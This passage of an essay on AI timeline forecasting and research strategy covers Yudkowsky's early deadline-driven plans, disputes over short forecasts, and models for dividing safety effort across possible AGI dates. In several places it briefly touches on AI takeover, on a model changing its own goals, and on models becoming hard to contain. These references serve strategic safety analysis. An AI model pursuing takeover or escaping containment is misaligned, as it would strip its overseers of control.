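After MIRI opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky replaced his plan for an AI industry with one for a private research team. In January 2001, a reader of his mailing list remarked that his date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and had cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. His range still extended to 2020, but 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

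Another reason, unrelated to technology, was that he had stopped asking whether he would ever draw a pension and started asking how soon he must act to get something done before the Singularity. The second question calls for an earlier date, because a deadline should be early enough to be safe. He had described 2005 as a target rather than the most likely date.

Even so, although his estimate for AI was the best in the table, his forecast for nanotechnology, which set the deadline, was the worst. It was badly wrong, giving nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, when it did not arrive.

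Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) uses this episode to argue that people should not defer too much to Yudkowsky's later forecasts of doom. The Flare team had promised that its language would solve problems no other language realistically could, and Garfinkel knew of no promising later work based on Yudkowsky's AI designs. He admits that he deliberately picked poor predictions and that a fuller list would look better. Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a fair request about his opinions, but the plan still shows how a planner can reason carefully from a deadline that is not real.

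### Why MIRI gave up its founding aim

Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly because of the deadline, and he thought an AI built quickly would be safe. According to MIRI, its founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

He argued that building the machine could not be a mistake. If some things really are right, he reasoned, a mind much cleverer than ours will discover them and act on them. If nothing is right, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than any other. The first part of this argument fails if a machine can know what is right without caring about it. The second leaves out that people want to live, whether or not anything is right.

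Bostrom saw the first problem early. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) told him that if something is objectively moral, beings after the Singularity will follow the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason this should become impossible above some level of intelligence. Yudkowsky later wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality".

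Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In June 2001, two years before the date MIRI gives for its change of direction, he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI. In it, he warned that the harm from failure could be as large as the benefit from success, with no upper limit on either. He still intended then to build such an AI soon.

A longer forecast does not explain the change. Garfinkel quotes an essay from about 2005 in which Yudkowsky still thought a very small, brilliant team could build AGI with his latest theory. A later date would also not have been enough to make him stop, because moving the deadline from 2010 to 2040 would only have given him thirty more years to build the same unsafe machine.

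The false deadline made the danger worse. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, so he wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of Singularity it got. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nanotechnology had an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone and a hurried AI had a 50 per cent chance. Hurrying would then cut the risk by 30 points. But if nanotechnology was not coming, hurrying would add as much as 50 points of risk with no benefit. A false deadline can therefore make a reckless project look like the safer choice. MIRI had neither the money nor the knowledge to build such an AI, so the mistake did little harm.

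### Were short forecasts a scam?

AI developers use a similar argument when they say they must build AGI before a less careful rival does. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised this argument in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). She compared it to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles to justify building more of their own.

Taylor argued that money and status encourage people to predict AGI too soon, since a project attracts more funding if it promises large results quickly. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union later committed 1.3 billion euros to his project. No one has yet simulated a human brain. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year effort to lead the world in AI, which cost about $400 million and missed many of its goals.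 Some American scientists said privately that their colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more money from the U.S. government.

She also thought that the field punished its critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that deep learning could not reason, other researchers told him to propose something better or to make his case at academic conferences. An organisation she did not name said AGI would probably come within twenty years, but it kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might speed up AGI, so outsiders could not check the claim. Taylor thought that these people were mainly deceiving themselves rather than lying. She did not rule out AGI within twenty years.

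Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam. He also thought somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines. As examples, other readers noted that researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to sound cautious, and that famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had publicly said AGI was far away. Zachary Lipton, one of the critics Taylor quoted, said he was even more sceptical than Marcus about AGI coming soon. He and others had mainly been annoyed that Marcus seemed to claim credit for an old observation.

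One exchange did reach the technical disagreement, which was about how much experience a human-level AI would need. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. A draft model that Taylor defended gave a 99 per cent chance that training a human-level AI would take at least 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games. A critic put the chance nearer 50 per cent and asked where such confidence came from. Taylor answered that acting sensibly in the world for a month is much harder to learn than a single game of Go. That is surely true, but developers largely avoided the problem by first training their systems on text, in which people had already recorded what they had learned.

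Later events support Taylor's account of the incentives better than her conclusion. In Benjamin Todd's scoring, the heads of AI companies, who have the strongest financial reasons to predict fast progress, were slightly too optimistic, but most other people expected too little progress. The pressures towards short forecasts were real but weaker than whatever made most forecasts too long.

Her technical judgement has proved less accurate. She largely agreed with Marcus, who had written in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to make logical inferences. AI systems built on deep learning have since proved famous theorems. One participant in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and said the people promoting AI had been right about its direction, whatever their motives. MIRI's 2017 decision to give more weight to AGI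 before 2035 also looks sensible today.

Taylor's complaint about secrecy is still a good one. As a partial remedy, a reader suggested that forecasters could publish their full probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding, so that others could decide how far to trust the hidden part. The secrecy matters to anyone choosing a slow project, who might abandon decades of work because of an argument they are not allowed to see.

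### The slow projects nobody started

Another reader of Taylor's essay complained that people often answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", usually meaning 5 to 25 years. The reader thought most of those people did not have ten-year plans either, and were using short timelines as a reason not to think about hard projects.

Planners rarely rejected slow projects only because they would come too late. Muehlhauser worried mainly that genetic enhancement would speed up science in general, and FHI left the subject partly because other risks seemed more important. Still, nobody made a serious effort at enhancement. In his 2026 *FAQ*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says he regrets not starting on it a decade ago, "rather than bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem". He expects people who delay now to feel the same regret in ten years.

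What fifteen years of well-funded work from 2011 would have achieved is conjecture. The table applies the schedules discussed earlier.

| Project begun in 2011 | Where it might be in 2026 (conjecture) | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic enhancement | On the fast schedule, children of about nine; on the slow one, a method still five years from use | Adult researchers, until 2037 at the earliest |
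| Adult enhancement | Five three-year experiments finished, and perhaps a method that works | Any guarantee that such a method exists |
| Brain emulation | A convincing fly or fish, and perhaps a complete map of a mouse brain | A human emulation |

The fast schedule is probably too optimistic for a project begun in 2011. Scientists did not yet have CRISPR, now the standard tool for editing genes, and the first useful genetic scores for intelligence were still years away. The software that traces neurons today relies on machine learning that barely existed then. Some of the early work would have gone into problems that later tools made easy, so starting fifteen years earlier would have moved the finish up by less than that. Adult enhancement is the only one of the three that might have produced better researchers by now, and Benson-Tilsen considers it the least likely to work.

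The head start could still have been valuable. Under the fast schedule, a genetic enhancement project begun at the end of 2011 would finish its alignment research in 2047, while one begun now would finish in 2062. If AGI has a 7 per cent chance of arriving each year from now on, the earlier start would raise the chance of finishing before AGI arrives from 7 to 22 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would raise that chance from 70 to 81 per cent. Both comparisons assume that the full fifteen-year head start carries over to the finish date, so they overstate the gain.

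A reader in the 2019 discussion used cooking to explain why slow work can be urgent. Someone who wants coffee in fifteen minutes and fresh bread in an hour should heat the oven first, because the coffee takes only ten minutes and the bread needs the whole hour. By the same reasoning, a planner in 2011 who expected AGI around 2045 should have started on genetics at once, since a 36-year project had no time to spare. People can miss the last chance to start in time without noticing, because nothing happens that day to alert them.

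### What people can recover from each mistake

A slow project can still produce something useful even if AGI arrives before it is finished. Tools for choosing healthier embryos would help parents who have no interest in AI, and brain maps may help doctors. MIRI is also a by-product of a failed plan, since Yudkowsky and his donors founded it to build the kind of AI it now wants governments to ban. But not all by-products are good. Partial brain emulations could help people build brain-like AI, and some of the outreach meant to make AGI safer helped its developers find investors.

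A project that nobody starts leaves much less to build on. Money cannot quickly make up for emulation researchers whom nobody trained, or for the years in which enhanced children would have been growing up. *FAQ* calculates that if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, getting a working solution in 50 years instead of 40 adds about five percentage points of risk.

This is a good argument for starting slow projects early, but it leaves out what the same people could have done instead. If AGI arrives in 2030, a biologist who spent the 2020s on embryos can't spend those years testing AI systems. The by-products of her work do little to help the world survive, though they may be valuable if it does. The argument is strongest for work that needs few resources and that nobody can speed up later, such as collecting genetic data or training a first group of specialists.

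How much the decade Benson-Tilsen regrets matters depends on when AGI comes. If he and a well-funded team had started in 2016 and kept to the fast schedule, their oldest children would now be about four. If AGI comes in the next few years, those children would make no difference to it, and he would have given up only alignment work that he no longer values much. If it comes in the 2050s, they could be among the people working on it, and the lost decade would have mattered a great deal.

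## How should effort be divided when the date is unknown?

If nobody knows when AGI will arrive, some people should prepare for an early date and others for a late one. Early dates deserve more effort than their probability alone suggests, because if AGI comes early, few people will have had time to prepare. Slow work also deserves some of the effort, especially the parts that neither money nor better AI could speed up later. Researchers at FHI worked out much of this reasoning in 2014 and 2015, when most experts thought AGI was decades away. Recent disputes are mainly about how to apply it now that some forecasters expect AGI within a year or two.

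### Working now or working later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He began with a reason to wait, which is that people see distant problems poorly. He called this nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that another part of AI mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers were about to solve her problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

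Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. One is course-setting, or finding out which problems to work on, because a movement that trains specialists for the wrong risk wastes more effort the longer it continues. Another is self-improvement, such as getting an education or gaining political influence, because people who gain skills or influence early have longer to use them. A third is growth. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

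He also considered serial depth, the need to complete some steps before others can begin, but he was less certain how much it mattered. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. That is far too short for some plans in this field, such as ones that rely on children growing up.

Ord advised people to spend the next decade mainly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. Money, influence and trained people would be useful whatever the final problem turned out to be. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real, or that gave the subject enough academic standing to attract more people.

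Ord's advice has held up fairly well. MIRI's theory of ideal reasoners was an example of nearsightedness, because it fit poorly with the neural networks that came to dominate AI. The researchers and funders the early movement recruited proved more useful. But Ord relied on surveys that put AGI 25 to 35 years away, and growth helps only if the people it brings in have enough time left to do the work.

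### Why early dates deserve extra weight

Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at FHI, thought that uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more direct research straight away. Many people could prepare for AI that arrived in 2060, but only those already working on the problem could prepare for AI that arrived soon. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work matters ten times as much if others will do 100 years of work on the problem as if they will do 1,000.

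He compared AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L, for later). If extra work today does not change how much work other people do, the ratio of its value in the two cases is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well people can aim their work at it today, and r is the total effort it will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI for estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that people could aim work at early AI 1.5 times as well, and that later AI would receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI.

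Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. Under this assumption, if someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher as the field grows. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, and his colleagues' median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work as earlier AI. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on earlier AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded only tentatively that the field should pay more attention to early dates.

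The inputs were rough guesses from at most eight people. Estimates of how much more effort later AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. With 1.4 instead of 10, work on later AI is the better choice even in the first model. The argument shows that a less likely date can deserve more work, but the numbers are too uncertain to determine how much more.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that fear of embarrassment led people to neglect early dates. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will very probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was right. The period he called "soon" ends in 2035, and Scott Alexander now forecasts about an even chance that AGI will arrive by then.

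The same reasoning still strongly favours work aimed at early dates. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 20, and work on safety grows by 10 per cent a year. Ignoring past work, the field will do about 6 times this year's amount of work by the early date and 57 times by the late one. An extra year of work aimed at the early date is then about nine times as valuable as one aimed at the late date. If the field grows by 25 per cent a year, it is more than forty times as valuable. But the comparison assumes that people who start later can do the work for the late date just as well, which is false for work that takes decades.

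Saving money for later also has risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued in 2022 that funders should probably spend more right away. It estimated that funding linked to effective altruism had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, and named the FTX Foundation among the funders with money to allocate. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation, went bankrupt that November. Cotton-Barratt had listed unforeseen events like this as a reason to value early results.

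### What a ten-year head start is worth

Benson-Tilsen's estimates of what a slow plan gains by finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 come from a simple formula. The extra effort to finish early matters only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If AGI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, the probability of that is

gain = (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain, in percentage points |
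|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 66.9 per cent | 60.5 per cent | 6.4 |
| 2 per cent | 44.6 per cent | 36.4 per cent | 8.2 |
| 5 per cent | 12.9 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 5.2 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 1.0 |
| 20 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 0.01 |

The gain is largest when AGI has about a 2.2 per cent chance of arriving each year. At higher rates, AGI probably arrives before the plan is ready on either schedule. At lower rates, the plan is more likely to be ready in time even without the extra effort.

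Most people are unsure which row of the table describes the world. Suppose someone gives 80 per cent weight to a 20 per cent yearly chance of AGI, and 20 per cent weight to a 2 per cent yearly chance. Her median date for AGI is just over four years away, but finishing the plan ten years sooner is still worth about 1.6 points to her (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 8.2), and more than 99 per cent of that comes from the slower, 2 per cent case. If she had first averaged the two rates to 16.4 per cent, she would have calculated a gain of only 0.06 points and dismissed the plan.

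These figures assume that the plan is certain to succeed and that AGI is certain to cause a catastrophe without it. If the plan has a one in five chance of working, and AGI has a one in two chance of causing a catastrophe without it, the 1.6 points fall to 0.16. Benson-Tilsen states the assumption about catastrophe in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), and also assumes that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives. This last assumption is doubtful for his own plan, since enhanced people might help build AGI.

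The same essay replaces the fixed dates with a schedule for intelligence amplification. It assumes that the enhanced people can begin solving problems twenty years after the method exists, and that they must then complete ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, having the method ready in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk that AGI arrives before the research is finished by 2.3 percentage points. Having it ready in 10 years instead of 15 reduces that risk by only 1.8 points, because AGI is more likely to have arrived by then. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that some readers will doubt that anyone could speed up such a plan by five or ten years.

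The same effort could also speed up a shorter project. For the person with a median of four years, finishing a project in two years instead of three would be worth 10.6 points if the project were certain to work. Saving one year on the short project is therefore worth more to her than saving ten on the long one, unless the long one is at least 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a difference is plausible because he sees almost no chance of solving alignment within a few years. Someone who gives a short project even a modest chance of success should usually choose it, even if they fully agree with him about when AGI will arrive.

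### Early dates, late dates and crowded fields

Those who favour concentrating on early dates add that such work is easier to target, since AGI would arrive in a world much like today's. They also argue that a person who prepares for AGI in 2028 can turn to longer projects if it has not arrived by then, while a person who prepares for 2050 cannot recover the lost time if it comes in 2028. This argument is good for work that can wait, but a twenty-year project postponed until 2029 will not be ready before 2049.

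Benson-Tilsen replies in his *FAQ* that very short timelines leave few ways to succeed. He borrows the card-game advice to "play to your outs", which means that a losing player should play for the few cards that could still win the game. On this view, preparing for the cases in which success is possible is worth more than slightly improving a hopeless position. But the improvements are slight only if the position really is hopeless, and people who think alignment may be fairly easy see many more outs in the next few years.

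The best choice also depends on what someone can contribute. In its 2026 note on short timelines, Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policy specialists who want to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated within a few years, because they can start immediately and there will be few of them. Funders probably achieve more if automation takes until about 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well. Slower progress may also give funders a period when they can pay for research by AI systems before more powerful systems exist. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing a coup, should focus on dates more than ten years away.

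Forethought also estimated that, if people prevented a takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent better if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition could leave a handful of people in control. Reducing the risk of takeover by 1 point in 2035 would then do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. The two authors warn that they might have got the opposite result on a different day. Their advice to researchers and funders is more reliable, since it rests mostly on how quickly each group can put its resources to use.

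A group can divide its effort badly even if everyone agrees on the most urgent work. Benson-Tilsen explains in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* how this happens. Suppose people correctly agree that projects which help within ten years matter most. Each funder then pays for only the few top-ranked projects. Projects that would help in thirty years get nothing, and researchers stop proposing them because they do not expect funding.

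If returns to effort are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, each kind of work should get a share of the total effort roughly equal to its share of the total weight. The weight of each kind of work is the probability that it will be needed, multiplied by how much each doubling of effort would improve the chance of success. If work on early dates has 80 per cent of the weight, it should get about 80 per cent of the effort. In a field where 990 of 1,000 people already worked on early dates, the next person should choose slow work.

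This rule needs two corrections. First, some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size, so giving each a tiny share may be useless. Second, people who join later will also help prepare for the later dates. Slow work can therefore take less than its full share today if those people can do it just as well, but any part of it that needs an early start should keep its share.

### Planning across a broad range of dates

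Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which advises people to stop deciding whether timelines are short or long and to plan for the whole range of credible dates. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it was 2038, but his 80 per cent range ran from 3 to 100 years.

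Even people known for short timelines spread their forecasts over many years. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance that AI matching the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after, and 24 per cent in later terms. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two-thirds of cases.

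Ord warns officials against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. The second is to wait until the date is certain, when only blunt and hurried responses will be possible.

A later date also means a less familiar world. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies might lead AI development, China might have its own advanced chip industry, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. People who take late dates seriously should therefore be more open to policies that look impossible now, and less willing to compromise their values to please those now in power. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

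Ord uses his own career as an example. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought AGI was too close for him to write another. He now considers that a mistake. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so a new book would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

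Much of this advice still holds under a shorter forecast. For the person described earlier, with a median of about four years, a five-year project keeps 44 per cent of its value. It would have to be 2.3 times as good as one that produced results immediately, and an advantage of that size is not unusual. But a forty-year plan keeps only 9 per cent, so it would have to be about eleven times as good. Ord's examples support books, doctorates and new organisations much better than the slowest early plans.

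He thinks that governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early dates. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, but he is unsure because nobody has a full picture of who is working on what. He also notes that safety research is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes it more valuable to do now. In 2014 he recommended leaving most of this research to later decades, many of which may no longer be available.

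### What can wait for better AI?

People can save effort by leaving some problems to more capable AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the suggestion that once people have an aligned superintelligence, it can solve every other problem. This makes sense for some work. For example, if AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, someone who searches for them without such AI today can help only until it is available.

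According to Forethought, people should prepare early if a problem will arrive before AI that can solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a later superintelligence would then belong to that group. Early preparation also matters if an opportunity will disappear. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of having it all. They could agree to share while neither knows who will win, but afterwards the winner would have no reason to do so.

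Finally, some tasks take years however much intelligence is available. Governments must negotiate treaties, people must learn enough to make good decisions, and politicians serve fixed terms. Forethought thinks most preparation for nanotechnology can wait, though a few people should learn about it now.

The table applies this test to the plans discussed earlier.

| Plan | What later AI could speed up | What needs an early start |
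|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Tracing neurons and designing microscopes | Training staff and running long experiments on living tissue |
| Genetic enhancement | Finding useful genetic variants and improving laboratory methods | Following people's health for years and raising the children |
| Agent foundations | Proving theorems and testing definitions | Deciding what a good definition must achieve |
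| A halt | Drafting rules and analysing inspection data | Winning public support and reaching an agreement before one country is far ahead |

Alignment itself fails the test, because people must solve it before they can trust a superintelligence to help, though they may be able to leave parts of it to weaker systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "anytime" approach, which the company could put into practice whenever very capable AI arrived. The approach concentrates on dangers from AI built with current methods. It postpones dangers that would need abilities not yet in sight, since researchers will understand those better when they are closer, as in Ord's argument about nearsightedness.

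The policy works only if new abilities appear gradually and safety research speeds up along with AI development. DeepMind also needs to notice when its reason for postponing work on a danger no longer holds. In April 2025 it set aside the risk that a model might develop new concepts while reasoning and change its goals as a result, partly because models seemed too weak to do this. Eighteen months later, the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggested that AI could invent useful concepts. That is a good reason to look at the risk again, although it does not show that any model's goals have changed.

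Vladimir Nesov goes further in the 2025 post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argues that even a hopelessly incomplete theory can be useful, because researchers can give it to a later AI and ask the AI to continue the work. Without such a start, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This would be a reason to work on agent foundations even if people would need decades to finish it.

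One reader objected that a later AI will pursue the theory only if somebody gives it the computing power, so researchers must convince the AI companies that their ideas are worth pursuing. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models, as they do now. A third thought that short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful, since it took time away from testing existing systems. A mistaken theory could also send the AI in the wrong direction.

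Nesov's argument supports some kinds of theoretical work better than others. AI can already prove difficult theorems, so one more proof would be of little use to a future system. A clear statement of the problem, with a record of failed attempts and why they failed, would be much more useful.

AI companies face a similar choice on a scale of months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that normally gives 50 per cent of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when such a developer should pause to learn more about safety. If it pauses late, stronger models can make safety research more productive, and less development remains that could make the findings obsolete. But the developer will have waited too long if its models become hard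 to contain before the planned pause.

### Building a plan for several dates

A slow plan is worth more if it produces useful results along the way. Take the same person with a median of four years, and suppose a twenty-year project would reduce the risk by ten points, but only when finished. It is worth at most 1.4 points. If the project instead reduced the risk by two points every four years, it would be worth up to 2.7. Delivering the benefit in stages nearly doubles the project's value, even though the total benefit and the finishing date stay the same. Early results count here only if they reduce the risk from AI, which excludes by-products such as better medicine.

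People who run slow projects should also decide in advance what would make them stop. They can review the project every year or two, comparing the time it still needs with the latest forecasts and considering the best other use of its staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends explicit, observable triggers. It suggests that planners revise any assumption of a long timeline if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. It also advises matching each decision to the right kind of evidence. For example, policies on jobs can follow changes in the labour market, but security measures must follow what AI can do.

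Someone who drops a slow project should also decide what would make her return to it. If ten years pass without AGI, the person who gave the slow case 20 per cent should raise that to about 66 per cent. The project she rejected in 2026 could then be one of the best available, but it will be hard to restart if nobody has kept the data or trained someone to take over.

It also helps to start with the work that cannot be sped up later. Suppose a plan needs ten years of training and safety trials that cannot be shortened, and ten years of laboratory work that more money or better AI could cut to two. After ten years, a team that began with the training and trials could finish in two more years in an emergency, while a team that began with the laboratory work would still need ten. Some plans do not allow this order, because a team cannot test a method it has not yet developed. But most teams can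 start early on training people, collecting long-term data and talking to regulators, which costs far less than a full project.
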